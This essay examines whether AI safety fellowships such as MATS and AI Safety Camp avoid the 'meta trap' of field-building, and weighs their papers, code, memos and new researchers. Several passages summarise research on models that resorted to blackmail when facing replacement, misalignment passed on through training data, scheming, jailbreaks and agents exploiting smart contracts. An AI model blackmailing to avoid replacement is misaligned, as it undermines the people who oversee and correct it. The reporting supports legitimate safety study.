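# Do AI safety research fellowships avoid the meta trap?

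## What the fellowships are and what the meta trap is

AI safety research fellowships are fixed-term programmes that pair newcomers with more experienced researchers. Participants are expected to produce a piece of research or policy work, usually a paper, code or a policy memo. AI safety is the field concerned with preventing serious harm from advanced AI systems, whether because the systems pursue aims their makers never intended or because people misuse them. AI Safety Camp, a mostly online programme of part-time volunteer teams, has run since 2018. MATS, now the largest fellowship, started in late 2021 and counted 631 alumni when it opened applications for its winter 2027 cohort.

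These programmes combine two kinds of work that people in the field distinguish. Object-level work addresses the problem itself, here through research or policy work meant to make AI safer. Meta work, or field-building, aims to get more or better people doing object-level work. A fellowship's organisers do meta work when they recruit, match, house and train fellows, who spend their weeks on object-level work. So a fellowship might escape an old complaint about meta work, that nobody can tell whether it leads to anything.

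### The meta trap

Peter Hurford named this complaint the "meta trap" in 2015. Hurford was a donor and writer in effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. He started from an argument he accepted. If a gift to the Against Malaria Foundation, which pays for bednets, does a lot of good, then a gift to a group that persuades others to support the Foundation should do even more, so long as each dollar the group spends brings in several. Likewise, someone who recruits two others to do valuable work has doubled what they could have done alone.

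Hurford thought that this reasoning, taken too far, leads to the meta trap, where a movement becomes good at growing but does little for its cause.

His main example was a plan he had funded in some form. A donor pays an employee's salary. The employee finds volunteer mentors, who advise new effective altruism chapters at universities. The chapters win over students, who graduate, earn money and donate to charities that the evaluator GiveWell recommends. The plan can fail at any step. The employee may be bad at finding mentors, or the mentors may do no better than the employee would have done advising the chapters directly. The chapters may never get started, or may attract students who don't donate.

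The chance that the whole chain holds is the product of the chances that each link holds, given that the earlier ones did. If there are five links and each is 80% likely to hold, the donor has about one chance in three (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33) of reaching the charities. An extra link can still be worth adding if it multiplies the result by enough. A link that doubles the yield is worth adding at a 60% chance of success (2 × 0.6 = 1.2) but not at 40% (2 × 0.4 = 0.8). Hurford granted that long chains could have high expected value, but he worried that the added risk might outgrow the added leverage as the levels piled up, and that people judge such plans badly. He compared the mistake to the conjunction fallacy, in which people rate a detailed story as more likely than one of its own parts.

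Besides a broken link, Hurford worried that a movement could stop pursuing any goal beyond its own growth. At college he had joked about a "Club Club" that would meet only to discuss how to advertise itself, recruit members and keep them. Similarly, if university chapters told students that founding chapters was the best thing anyone could do, instead of telling them to give to charity, the movement could add chapters every year without paying for any bednets.

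To avoid the trap, he suggested that plans face more scrutiny for each step between them and the good they are meant to do, and that more people in the movement have a substantial stake in object-level work. He aimed half of his own giving at the best meta projects he knew and half at GiveWell's top charities, though he did not claim that half was the correct figure. He also pointed out that GiveWell had grown mostly by doing its research well, with little marketing, so good object-level work may be one of the better ways to recruit. He did not think that effective altruism had fallen into the trap yet.

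Benjamin Todd, of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, replied the same year that people who ran meta projects already knew these arguments and that the open question was whether the current balance was right. He estimated that meta work took up less than 5% of the movement's resources and guessed that the right share was 10–20%, which would mean there was too little of it.

Rohin Shah, who helped to coordinate local effective altruism groups, added further traps in 2016. Meta organisations advertise their average results, but a new donation funds the next activity, which is probably weaker. They also have trouble with the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened to the same people and projects without the programme. Shah gave the example of an invented donor, Alice, who meets five organisations before doing an extra $2,000 worth of good. Each spent $1,000 on her, and each can correctly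 say that she would not have done it without its help. Each therefore reports a return of two to one, although together they spent $5,000 to produce $2,000 worth of good.

Shah also described how measurement goes wrong along a chain. Organisations that can't observe what they care about use a proxy, something they can count instead, such as the number of people who pledge to donate through a student group. If the group's leaders try to maximise pledges, they can use free food and some social pressure to collect many signatures from people who soon drop out. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less reliable once people aim at it. Shah did not believe things were that bad in the groups he knew, but he found milder versions plausible.

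In a distinction that matters for fellowships, one commenter on Shah's post observed that most of the traps seem not to affect people who promote work on a particular cause, and that Hurford had aimed his criticism at people who promote effective altruism in general and hope that good projects follow. Shah mostly agreed, but held that some of the traps remain even when the cause is fixed: a step in the chain can fail, the next dollar can do less good than the average one, and it is hard to know what would have happened otherwise.

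A research fellowship promotes work on one cause and asks its recruits to do some of that work before they leave, so it would have to change a great deal to become Club Club. But for that work to have an effect, the fellow has to finish something, the result has to be correct and worth knowing, and somebody who builds, studies or regulates AI has to act on it. Unlike a student chapter, a fellowship has a chance of getting object-level feedback, which is information about the quality of the research itself. Attendance, recruitment numbers and satisfaction scores don't count. MATS reported in its call for summer 2026 applicants that participants rated a recent programme 9.4 out of 10 on average, but Club Club might score just as well.

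### How a fellowship runs

MATS originally stood for ML (machine learning) Alignment and Theory Scholars, so its older documents call fellows "scholars". It now stands for Machine Alignment, Transparency and Security. Its next cohort will work in Berkeley and London from 19 January to 10 April 2027.

Applicants for that cohort went through three stages in the late summer and autumn of 2026. According to MATS, they could expect to start by writing two long answers, taking a 20-minute reasoning test and naming two referees. Those who wanted to do experimental work on AI models then took one or two standard assessments of research judgement and technical skill, including a coding test of three to five hours. Applicants who got through applied to "streams", each a research agenda under one or more mentors. The mentors ranked them, often after interviews and work tests, and applicants were then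 matched to streams based on these rankings and their own preferences. MATS's *Frequently asked questions* compares the process to applying to PhD supervisors, except that applicants need no earlier experience in AI safety.

Fellows work 40 hours a week for 12 weeks. MATS pays them $1,600 a week, or $19,200 in total, and provides travel, housing, an office, and lunch and dinner on weekdays. Under its winter 2027 terms, it also provides a budget for compute, the processing power used to run AI experiments, of up to $16,000 a month in technical streams and $8,000 in the others. Fellows can expect at least an hour a week with their mentor and more contact by message. Most also meet weekly with a research manager, a staff member who follows the project, helps when it stalls, and advises on anything from research strategy to conference submissions.

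Who chooses the project depends on the mentor, as the stream descriptions in MATS's *Autumn 2026* show. In the Anthropic stream, mentors from that AI company pitch projects in an opening session, and fellows may pitch too. Fellows try some out for about a week, and from the second week each works on one under a primary mentor. Two mentors who study scheming, in which an AI system deceives its overseers, set the overall direction themselves. A biosecurity mentor gives fellows wide latitude, subject to agreement that the project is useful and viable. A paper from such a stream may therefore address a question chosen by the fellow or by the mentor, and readers usually cannot tell which.

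Fellows submit a research plan midway through the 12-week programme and present their work at a symposium at the end. MATS does not list a finished paper among the deliverables for those 12 weeks. Papers often need the extension, a further 6 or 12 months in which fellows continue with mentorship, compute and a stipend of $7,680 a month. To get in, fellows need their mentor's endorsement and must pass a double-blind review of their work from the first 12 weeks. More than 80% of those who apply succeed. MATS (2026) reported that about 75% of all fellows continue, and estimated that the extension makes up about 60% of the total time fellows spend in the programme. An assessment at 12 weeks therefore covers plans and presentations, while most papers are completed later by fellows whom mentors and reviewers have already selected.

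The programme has grown quickly. A summary on Longterm Wiki lists 120 fellows and 100 mentors for summer 2026, the largest cohort up to then. The ten-week round that ended on 4 December was the first autumn cohort, part of what MATS described as a move to three fellowships a year. For its research as a whole, MATS reports more than 215 publications, over 17,000 citations and an h-index of 59, meaning that 59 of the papers have at least 59 citations each.

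There are now seven tracks. Five cover experiments, theory, strategy and forecasting, policy and governance, and the security of AI systems. The autumn 2026 round added biosecurity and a track called Founding and Field-Building, for people who want to launch new AI safety initiatives. Some fellows in that track will learn to do meta work. Training field-builders adds a step between the fellowship and direct work that research fellowships otherwise leave out, so Hurford's request for extra scrutiny applies to this track much as he wrote it.

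AI Safety Camp works in nearly the opposite order, starting with the project. For the January to April 2026 edition, it invited people with a project idea and some research experience to apply as project leads. The organisers helped the successful applicants turn their ideas into workable plans, and the leads then picked their teams from the people who applied to join. Team members give at least ten hours a week. Under the published timetable, teams meet weekly for about three months, keep their own hours in between, and present at the end, probably at an online conference. The camp has no separate layer of senior mentors from the big laboratories, so a project depends heavily on its lead. The next edition was taking applications for teams until 29 November, according to cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026).

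The camp is also far cheaper. AI Safety Camp's *AISC9 has ended and there will be an AISC10* reports that two staff ran it for 159 participants in 2024. For the twelfth edition, AI Safety Camp asked donors for up to $126,000 to cover basic costs, including the organisers' salaries and up to $1,000 per project for tools and compute. The same sum would pay the 12-week stipends of six MATS fellows. Participants can't count on being paid. The funding case for the eleventh edition proposed $1,000 for a team member and $1,500 for a lead, but only if the money came in and only for those who said it would help their work. The organisers have warned supporters at least once that the programme might close.

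AI Safety Camp's organisers also make a more modest claim for the research, describing the camp as "primarily a learning-by-doing training program". They check that each project has a plausible theory of change, meaning an account of how the work would lead to the hoped-for result under reasonable assumptions, and invite readers to decide for themselves which projects they believe in. Their list of what the 2025 teams produced includes published papers, community resources, grants for follow-up research and moves into full-time jobs. The first project on the list is "Growing PauseAI". PauseAI is a campaign group that wants a halt to the development of the most advanced AI. Judging by its title, the project aimed to grow that movement, even though it also produced an output.

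Other programmes fall somewhere between these two:

- SPAR, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, is part-time and remote. It pairs mentees with mentors for three months, and SPAR offered more than 130 projects in spring 2026. Mentees choose to give between 5 and 20 hours a week, and the round ends in what SPAR's *Research program for AI risks* calls a Demo Day.
- Pivotal is a further fellowship with a public list of projects, one of the four whose lists Garg, in *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships*, compared in December 2026.
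- GovAI, a research centre for AI governance, runs three-month fellowships in which participants "conduct a research project of their choice", according to GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Research Track*. A parallel track prepares people for jobs in AI governance outside research, and GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Applied Track* offers them £12,000 for the three months.
- The Anthropic Fellows Program lasts four months and has taken more than 200 people since early 2025. Anthropic provides mentors, who pitch the project ideas, and about $15,000 a month for compute. The stipend that Anthropic advertised for its 2026 cohorts was $3,850 a week.
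- LASR Labs, in London, puts three or four people on a team for 13 weeks, and LASR Labs builds the whole programme around getting one academic-style paper written and submitted.

Few applicants get in. Estimates from May 2026, repeated by cleverhack, put acceptance rates at 3–10% for the selective full-time programmes, around 20% for the part-time remote ones and near 1.6% for Anthropic's. People who get in often have other good options, which makes it harder to guess what they would have done without the fellowship. They can also go through more than one programme, and each can then count the same researcher among its successes, as Alice's five organisations did.

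## The view that papers, code and memos let a fellowship be judged directly

On this view, research fellowships avoid the meta trap because donors can read what the fellows wrote, whereas donors to student chapters have to wait years to learn whether the students give anything away. The view requires only that people outside the programme can find out whether the work is good, not that it is good.

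### How a fellowship answers Hurford's worries

Hurford worried most about long chains of steps. If, for illustration, each step succeeds 70% of the time given that the earlier ones did, his student-chapter plan, which had about five steps, succeeds 17% of the time (0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17). A fellowship has two steps, on a generous count: the fellow produces a sound result, and somebody acts on it. It succeeds 49% of the time (0.7² = 0.49). A critic could fairly split the first step into finishing the work and getting it right, which lowers the figure to 34%, still twice that of the five-step plan.

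Nobody has measured these percentages, and real steps differ in difficulty. But if the percentages were right, the five-step plan would have to do nearly three times as much good whenever it worked to match the two-step plan in expected value (0.49 ÷ 0.168 ≈ 2.9). Hurford doubted whether people would judge such a plan soberly.

Quick results make sober judgement easier, because the backers of a plan that pays off in ten years can go on believing in it until then. MATS sees research plans and presentations within 12 weeks and most papers within about another year. Anthropic asks its fellows to aim for a public output, such as a paper, from four months' work. Projects can also fail quickly. In May 2025, Anthropic fellows were searching open-weight models for internal features corresponding to a "misaligned persona". They dropped the idea after learning that OpenAI had done similar work, and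 shared their initial results in *Finding "misaligned persona" features in open-weight models*. A student chapter might carry on with a redundant plan for years before anyone pointed out the redundancy.

Hurford also wanted more people in the movement to have a real stake in object-level work. Mentors in research fellowships usually do, because research is their job. Anthropic lists its fellows' projects along with the researchers who mentored them, among them Nicholas Carlini on computer security and Jack Lindsey on the internal workings of models. A mentor who supervises a bad project loses hours of research time and may end up with their name on a bad paper, and they know enough to spot a flawed experiment before that happens. (Such mentors might have produced the same work without a fellow, which bears on how much credit the fellowship deserves but not on whether the work can stand up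 to scrutiny.)

Finally, a fellowship's value depends less than a student chapter's on whether recruits follow through. A chapter's work on a student who joins but never donates funds no bednets, whereas other people can still use a fellow's finished paper even if the fellow goes back to physics the next day. This is less true of software, which needs somebody to maintain it, and not true at all of a project that stops halfway.

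### Papers

Reviewers for a conference or journal usually read a paper within a few months of submission. They judge whether the methods support the conclusions, but they sometimes disagree, and they rarely rerun anything. Other researchers can repeat the experiment, which might take days for a cheap study of an openly released model, and if they get the same result, it is probably real. It often takes a year or more for other researchers to build on a paper. When they do, it shows that they found the work worth using, though people sometimes build on mistakes.

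One of the best-known MATS papers is *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, which the fellow Arjun Panickssery wrote with Samuel Bowman and Shi Feng. Developers often use language models to grade text, both in benchmarks and in training. A grader shows "self-preference" if it scores its own text above text that people consider equally good. The researchers tested whether models do this because they recognise their own writing. According to the abstract on MATS's website, GPT-4 and Llama 2 could to some extent tell their own text from text by people or other models, with no special training. When the researchers fine-tuned models (trained them further), self-preference rose linearly with the ability to recognise their own text. The explanation that self-recognition causes self-preference held up when they tested the obvious alternatives in controlled experiments.

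The machine-learning conference NeurIPS accepted the paper in 2024, and MATS lists 449 citations for it, though many may be passing mentions. Still, anyone who uses a model as a grader can act on the finding immediately by choosing one that didn't write any of the text being graded.

The Anthropic Fellows Program produced the discovery of an effect that Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues call subliminal learning. Developers often train one model, the "student", to imitate the outputs of another, the "teacher", and filter those outputs to remove anything undesirable. The researchers gave a teacher a fondness for owls and had it generate sequences of numbers. A student trained on the numbers came to prefer owls too. Misalignment also passed from teacher to student, even after rigorous filtering. But according to Anthropic's summary of the research, the effect occurs only when both models started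 from the same base model.

An outside group can test that last condition, because the effect should vanish if the student starts from a different model. Developers can also act on it by not pairing a student with a teacher built on the same model when they don't trust the teacher. Other groups have since published their own attempts to explain the effect. Anthropic features the discovery prominently when it advertises the programme, but names no developer that has changed its training because of it.

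Persona vectors, another result from the same programme in 2025, are directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to traits such as flattery or a tendency to invent facts. The researchers found them by comparing a model's activity when it showed a trait with its activity when it didn't. They could then push the model towards or away from the trait, watch for drift during training, and flag training data likely to cause it. They worked with small, openly released models, so another laboratory can repeat the experiments without Anthropic's help. As with subliminal learning, people who can use the result are easier to find than a product that depends on it.

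Reading a paper can also reveal value that its citation count doesn't reflect. The MATS fellow Niels uit de Bos and Adrià Garriga-Alonso examined three "circuits", parts of a neural network that earlier researchers had identified as carrying out particular tasks. They looked for the inputs on which each circuit behaved least like the full model. Two of the three failed to match it even on ordinary examples of the task they were supposed to explain. This finding matters to anyone relying on those circuits, but MATS lists only two citations for the paper.

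Mathematical work allows a stricter check, because a competent reader can go through the proof line by line. The MATS fellows Thomas Kwa and Drake Thomas, again with Garriga-Alonso, studied a common safeguard used when developers train models to earn a high score from a system that predicts what people would approve of. Because the score is sometimes wrong, developers add a penalty for moving too far from the original model. The three proved that whether the penalty works depends on how the errors are distributed. If huge errors are rare enough ("light-tailed"), loosening the penalty lets the best models become arbitrarily useful. If huge errors are more common ("heavy-tailed"), some models can earn an arbitrarily high score while being no more useful than the original. The scoring systems they measured looked light-tailed, though they warned that future ones might not be. A reader can therefore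 accept the theorem and still doubt that the danger applies to present systems.

### Code

Code can be judged sooner. Anyone can check whether it runs, and within weeks of a release they can see whether people outside the project are reporting bugs or building on it. Adoption shows that somebody finds a tool worth using, but not that the tool measures the right thing.

Petri is an open-source tool for auditing language models, and Anthropic counts it among its fellows' published work. One model acts as the auditor and tests another in invented situations with simulated users and software. A third model scores the transcripts for behaviour such as deception. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, used an early version to build tests for Claude Sonnet 4.5. This is a very clear case of adoption, since the institute had no need to flatter the fellowship. Development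 also continued after the first project ended, and Anthropic had released Petri 2.0 by January 2026.

Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski, also Anthropic fellows, worked on a tool that draws "attribution graphs", partial maps of the internal steps that led a model to a particular output. Users can annotate a graph, guess what a feature does, then change the feature's value and see whether the output changes as expected. The tool is public, so readers can also use it to test explanations of supported models in other people's papers.

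The fellowship work that comes closest to protecting anybody is a less well-known method for responding quickly to new "jailbreaks", tricks that get a model to give help it is supposed to refuse. Developed by an Anthropic fellow, the method needs only a handful of attacks to block the whole class to which they belong. Anthropic describes it as a key component of its ASL-3 deployment safeguards, the protections it applies to models that might otherwise help people make weapons capable of mass casualties. Both steps of the short chain seem to have held here, and the second took place in a product that people use. But Anthropic paid for the fellowship, adopted the method and wrote the description, and an outsider can't easily tell how much worse the safeguards would be without the method.

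### Policy memos

The influence of policy work is harder to trace. An official may use a memo without citing it, or cite it in support of a decision already made. Public bodies often publish the responses to their consultations, so a reader can sometimes see a proposal enter the process within months, though a change in the law may take years. Adoption is also weak evidence of quality, because officials can adopt a bad idea.

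The most checkable recent example from GovAI is a forecast by Iyngkarran Kumar, then a winter fellow, and Sam Manning, a GovAI researcher. Some regulations apply to AI models whose training took more than a certain amount of computation, measured in floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs. The EU's AI Act has a threshold of 10²⁵ operations. The US AI Diffusion Framework, a set of export controls, had one of 10²⁶. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, estimated how many models would exceed each by the end of 2028:

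| Threshold (operations) | Median forecast | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ | 165 models | 103–306 |
| 10²⁶ | 81 models | 45–148 |

If the forecast is right, a rule that regulators wrote for a few exceptional models will cover many. Anyone can check this in 2028 by counting the models. For a rough comparison, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field, also projects that the number of models above any given threshold will rise faster and faster. Epoch AI counts only notable models, so its totals should be lower. The first model in its data above 10²⁶ operations was Grok-3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, in February 2025, two months before Kumar and Manning published.

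The forecast's uptake is harder to judge. Kumar and Manning presented it as a poster at a workshop on technical AI governance at ICML, a large machine-learning conference. GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists it among research meant to inform regulation that relies on such thresholds. The US government announced within weeks of publication that it would drop the Diffusion Framework, which left half of the forecast without a rule to inform. In Europe, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April, in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, that experts and EU governments had urged an update to the threshold and that the European Commission had not committed to one. The paper was timely and may have helped those who wanted a change, but nobody can trace a decision to it.

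GovAI has routes to decision-makers. Its annual report describes staff who advised on the scope of the AI Act through the Commission's research centre, and one who served as a vice-chair in drafting the Act's code of practice. The report doesn't attribute any policy change to a fellow's project. Another winter fellow, formerly of the British Foreign Office, studied how people in Chinese online media discuss Western essays on transformative AI. The project appears in the fellow's biography in IAPS's *2026 AI Policy Fellows*, which is evidence that it helped, or at least didn't hurt, an application for another fellowship, but not that a diplomat read the study.

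The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) offers a better example of a traceable route. Amin Oueslati, a fellow there in 2024, did a project on the same EU code of practice, which sets out how companies can meet their obligations under the AI Act. According to IAPS, Oueslati led the contribution of The Future Society, a non-profit, on identifying, assessing and mitigating risks. A reader could compare such a contribution with the final code, but if the two matched, the reader would still have to work out whether other participants had asked for the same thing.

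A fellow's work is easier to judge if somebody wanted it before it started. On GovAI's applied track, partner organisations can propose projects for fellows. Those that did so for summer 2026 included the UK AI Security Institute and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank. A partner can tell soon after delivery whether it used the work, but outsiders may never see it. GovAI's *Summer Fellowship 2026, Applied Track* mentions memos written to inform "live policy development" without saying which policies.

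Technical researchers' private work is also hard to judge. When MATS opened applications for its new Residency, a programme of 6 to 24 months for experienced researchers, it said that many of its strongest candidates had done their best work in confidence, without publishing it, or outside traditional research roles. A donor who judges a programme only by its public work may therefore miss some of the most important work.

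### Nobody can observe the reduction in risk

A paper can be sound and people can use it without anyone having measured whether it reduced risk. In Hurford's example the last step was a bednet, and researchers can compare malaria cases in villages with and without nets. AI safety researchers mostly want to prevent disasters that have not happened. They can't compare this world with one in which nobody discovered subliminal learning, and if no disaster happens, they won't know which papers helped prevent one.

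So they use proxies, and people inside the programmes know how unreliable these are. Ryan Kidd, who runs MATS, has written that "near-term proxies might be highly misleading". Anthropic similarly cautioned, in a study of whether AI agents could find ways to correct alignment failures in other models, that evaluations like Petri are only proxies for misalignment in the real world. A model trained to do well on Petri could still behave badly after release in situations the auditor didn't think to test.

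Some products might even increase the risk. Winnie Xiao and Cole Killian, two Anthropic fellows, worked on AI agents that found $4.6 million worth of exploitable flaws in smart contracts, programs that hold and move money on a blockchain. The agents also found two previously unknown flaws. These results are easy to verify by testing the exploits. But the work could warn defenders or encourage thieves, and the tests don't show which effect is larger.

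Some research is meant to affect its audience, and that effect can't be judged from the research itself. Anthropic's fellows placed 16 leading models in simulated companies, where the models could send emails and read sensitive information. When the models faced replacement or a conflict between goals, some from different developers resorted to harmful behaviour, including blackmail. Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment-science team on what appears to be the same exercise. The researcher said the point was to have something to describe to policymakers, with results "visceral enough to land with people". A reviewer can check whether the models attempted blackmail, but someone would have to ask the policymakers, and then find out what they did differently, to learn whether the demonstration had the intended effect.

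Defenders of fellowships can accept all of this and reply that it applies to AI safety research in general. A senior researcher at a large laboratory can't observe a reduction in risk either. They would argue that fellowships should be compared with field-building that produces no work to inspect. A group that runs introductory talks also depends on its recruits' eventual research making AI safer, and it can't observe that effect any better than MATS can. It also doesn't know whether the recruits will do research or whether that research will be any good. A fellowship can at least answer those two questions for the work its fellows do before they leave.

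This reply answers the complaint that nobody can tell whether field-building leads to useful research. It is weaker when the money could go directly to an experienced researcher, who would also produce papers that anyone can read. In that case the fellowship needs some other advantage, such as cheaper research, better projects or fellows who go on to do more research.

A donor who judges a fellowship by inspecting its work has to choose what to inspect. Most of the products described here come from lists that the programmes drew up to attract applicants or show what they had achieved. Petri is an example of a very good project, but ten projects picked at random from one cohort, including any that the fellows never finished, would be a better guide to what the next grant will buy.

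## The view that the main product is researchers

Several people who run or evaluate fellowships value the papers mainly because writing one teaches a newcomer how to do research and gives them something to show employers. On this view, most of a fellowship's good comes from the careers it starts or speeds up. A project that fails in its eighth week may have been worth funding if the fellow can now recognise a doomed project by the second week. If a fellow writes a sound paper but would have become a researcher anyway, the fellowship may have achieved less than the paper suggests.

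MATS says its mission is to help "grow the next generation of researchers". An earlier list of its aims also included impactful research, alongside preparing people for jobs and helping them found organisations. Alumni seem to see the programme similarly, since respondents to a 2025 MATS survey credited it with a stronger résumé almost as often as with better skills.

The fellows' papers may not show this kind of value at all. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the London safety organisation Apollo Research, thinks Apollo almost certainly wouldn't exist without MATS. In MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*, he explains that founders need to know and trust each other, and that the programme let Apollo's founders get to know each other and watch each other's research before they committed to anything.

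But if a fellowship is valued for the careers it produces, it is ordinary field-building and loses the short chain of steps that made it look safer than a student chapter. The fellow has to learn something, get a research job, produce sound results and have somebody act on them. If each step again succeeds 70% of the time, the whole chain succeeds 24% of the time (0.7⁴ ≈ 0.24), about half as often as the two-step chain. A career can contain dozens of papers, so success may be worth much more, but that is the argument from leverage that Hurford accepted and then worried about. Donors also have to wait years to see what alumni do, though they can look at some papers in the meantime.

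### Arb's count of new researchers

Holton and Yagudin (2024), in *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp (Arb Research)*, tried to count the researchers the camp had produced. The camp's organisers commissioned the work from Arb Research, a consultancy, for $10,000. Arb disclosed that its directors, Misha Yagudin and Gavin Leech, were alumni of the camp with friends in its community. Sam Holton investigated independently, but both directors and the camp's two organisers could comment before publication.

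Holton and Yagudin assumed that producing new researchers was the camp's most important effect, so their results can't confirm it. They argued for the assumption with a formula borrowed from the economics of growth:

Field productivity = number of researchers × effort × productivity per researcher × allocation

Allocation means how well the field matches people to projects. They argued that only the number of researchers can grow without limit, and that a short camp probably can't change the other factors for long. The second point is stronger, because doubling each researcher's productivity raises the product as much as doubling the number of researchers, and a ceiling on productivity matters only to a field that is near it. They also assumed that more AI safety research is good and that the camp does no harm.

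They surveyed participants from every camp, and 24 of the 249 replied. Four (17%) said the camp had been pivotal in getting them to start alignment research, and another eight said it had nudged them in a direction they were already going. People with strong feelings are more likely to answer such surveys, so 17% is probably too high. If the camp was pivotal for none of those who didn't reply, the rate drops to 4 in 249, or 1.6%.

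The survey also gave some evidence that projects work as hiring signals. Of the 20 people who answered the relevant question, 14 had listed their camp work on later applications, but only two of them thought it crucial to getting a grant or a safety job.

To avoid relying on volunteers, Arb also looked up 101 people from the fourth, fifth and sixth camps, which were all online and had taken place long enough ago for careers to develop. Holton and Yagudin counted someone as a possible new researcher if they had no publications before the camp and at least one on AI or AI safety afterwards, excluding the camp project and any work that followed on from it. The count therefore leaves out the outputs that a donor would read to judge a fellowship by its papers.

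Twenty-one people (21%) met this definition. Some had earlier research experience in AI or a related field and might well have published anyway. Arb excluded them, which left eight people (7.9%) who had plausibly changed career because of the camp. Holton estimated with 70% confidence that the figure for future camps would be 5–10%.

That range is narrow for a sample of this size. With 8 successes out of 101, sampling error alone gives a 70% interval of roughly 5–11%, so that range leaves almost no room for mistakes about who would have joined the field without the camp. Those mistakes could be large because the camp attracts people already interested in AI safety, which also makes a first paper published after the camp weak evidence that the camp caused it.

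Of the eight, Holton and Yagudin picked Fabien Roger, then at Redwood Research, as typical and Alex Mallen, then at EleutherAI, as the most impactful. Of the survey respondents who called the camp pivotal (Holton and Yagudin give the number as four in one place and five in another), they picked Gavin Leech, one of Arb's own directors, as typical. Leech wrote in the comments that the camp's main benefit had been a "hero licence", meaning encouragement to believe that one is allowed to try. Holton had expected virtually everyone to be heading into the field anyway, and was surprised by how many people owed their position to the camp.

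Arb did not assess research quality, which Holton and Yagudin considered too difficult. For publications, they relied on the organisers' own funding case, which named *Reflection Mechanisms as an Alignment Target*, *RL in Newcomblike Environments*, *Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes*, *AI Governance and the Policymaking Process*, and a paper on risk-averse decision-making. The version that Arb posted on the forum LessWrong adds *Goal Misgeneralization*. Follow-on projects had also raised about $600,000 in outside grants, with a median of $20,000 in initial funding, though a grant shows only that a funder liked the proposal.

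### What a new researcher costs

The ninth camp had 130 participants, not counting project leads. At Arb's rates it would produce about 7 to 13 new researchers (130 × 5% = 6.5, and 130 × 10% = 13). The organisers had proposed budgets from $60,000 to $300,000 a year. The table works out the cost per new researcher for a camp of that size, adding the lowest and highest rates that Arb's data could support:

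| Share who become researchers | New researchers | Cost each on a $60,000 budget | Cost each on a $300,000 budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6% (survey, non-respondents counted as zero) | 2 | $29,000 | $144,000 |
| 5% | 6.5 | $9,200 | $46,000 |
| 10% | 13 | $4,600 | $23,000 |
| 21% (everyone with a first publication) | 27 | $2,200 | $11,000 |

The most expensive case costs about 65 times as much as the cheapest. Budget accounts for a factor of 5 and the conversion rate for a factor of 13, so a donor who wants a better estimate should focus on the conversion rate. Holton and Yagudin used a round figure of 100 participants and got costs from $6,000 to $60,000. Their summary reports the two middle cases, $12,000 and $30,000.

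The sums also depend on a bigger camp converting people at the same rate. Arb's rate comes from three camps with 101 tracked participants in total, and the fourth camp had only 32 participants. If a camp of 130 admits people who are less committed, its extra places will produce researchers at a lower rate, as Shah warned of meta work generally. The budget also leaves out the participants' time. At the ten hours a week that the camp now asks for, 130 people would give 15,600 hours over 12 weeks, or between 1,200 and 2,400 hours for each new researcher, though those hours also produce projects.

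Holton and Yagudin then compared the camp with other uses of the money. The Long-Term Future Fund, a grantmaker, was paying about $53,000 a year for people to build up their skills and about $80,000 a year for a working AI safety researcher. A donor could spend that $80,000 on an existing researcher for a year, or create a new one for about $40,000, a figure above Arb's own middle estimates. They tentatively concluded that creating a researcher was slightly better than funding a typical project, because a university, company or government might pay for everything the new person did afterwards. If the same donor had to pay, the gain would be only the difference in value between the newcomer's project and the one that lost its funding. If the field was short of money and had enough researchers, more researchers wouldn't help.

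A commenter called Rocket pointed out that a strong new project displaces the weakest project that would otherwise have been funded, rather than the next-best one, which would still get money. A good new project is therefore worth more than Arb's wording implied. Holton agreed with the correction.

The researcher Jan Kulveit objected that the camps had differed too much in format, leadership and participants to evaluate as one thing. Holton replied that this was why the main estimate used only the three online camps, and Leech added that the estimate probably didn't generalise to the others. These replies answer the objection for past camps, but donors were deciding about future camps, which would be several times larger.

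### Conversion and acceleration

Ryan Kidd of MATS had a different objection to Arb's count of conversions, meaning people who would not have joined the field without the programme. He wrote that much of the impact MATS aims for comes from acceleration, which means helping people who might have entered AI safety anyway become competent researchers much sooner. MATS advised applicants to take an introductory course in AI safety before applying, so it was mostly choosing among people who had already heard the case for the field.

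A conversion is worth a whole career in the field, while an acceleration is worth the time saved plus any lasting improvement in the person's work. If a career lasts 30 years and every year counts equally, a programme has to speed up 30 people by a year to match one conversion. Arb's method can't measure partial gains. If the camp led someone to publish in 2021 instead of 2023, the method counts that person as either one new researcher or none.

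Kidd also called the comparison between $80,000 and $40,000 a "false equivalence", because a donor can't keep funding good independent researchers unless somebody trains them. Kidd thought the field was shorter of mentors than of money, and especially needed people who could choose and lead a project. Both programmes, Kidd said, had helped some participants and mentors become such people. Holton accepted that Arb had left this out, and explained that it had treated effects it couldn't measure as negligible to stay conservative. Leaving them out makes the estimate of benefits conservative, but it could skew the comparison between programmes, since the omitted effects may be larger in one than in another.

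Kidd proposed judging each programme by how well it does its job in a pipeline, where the camp and MATS both turn people who understand the problem into people who can work on it. Linda Linsefors, one of the camp's organisers, rejected the idea of a pipeline because people arrive at the camp at every stage, some come back, and one year's project lead may be the next year's team member. Linsefors accepted Kidd's description of what MATS applicants would otherwise do but said it didn't fit the camp's participants. Holton thought the two programmes complemented each other, with MATS a next step for many people from the camp, so their costs per researcher weren't directly comparable.

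According to Kidd, each additional MATS fellow in 2026 would cost $40,800, while the ninth camp's proposed budgets come to roughly $460 to $2,300 per participant. MATS can still be worth the money if it gets people into research soon enough. If a year of research is worth the $80,000 it cost the Long-Term Future Fund, an extra fellow would have to start research about six months sooner to cover the cost of the place (40,800 ÷ 80,000 ≈ 0.5), provided somebody else paid their salary for those months.

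### Quality-adjusted research years

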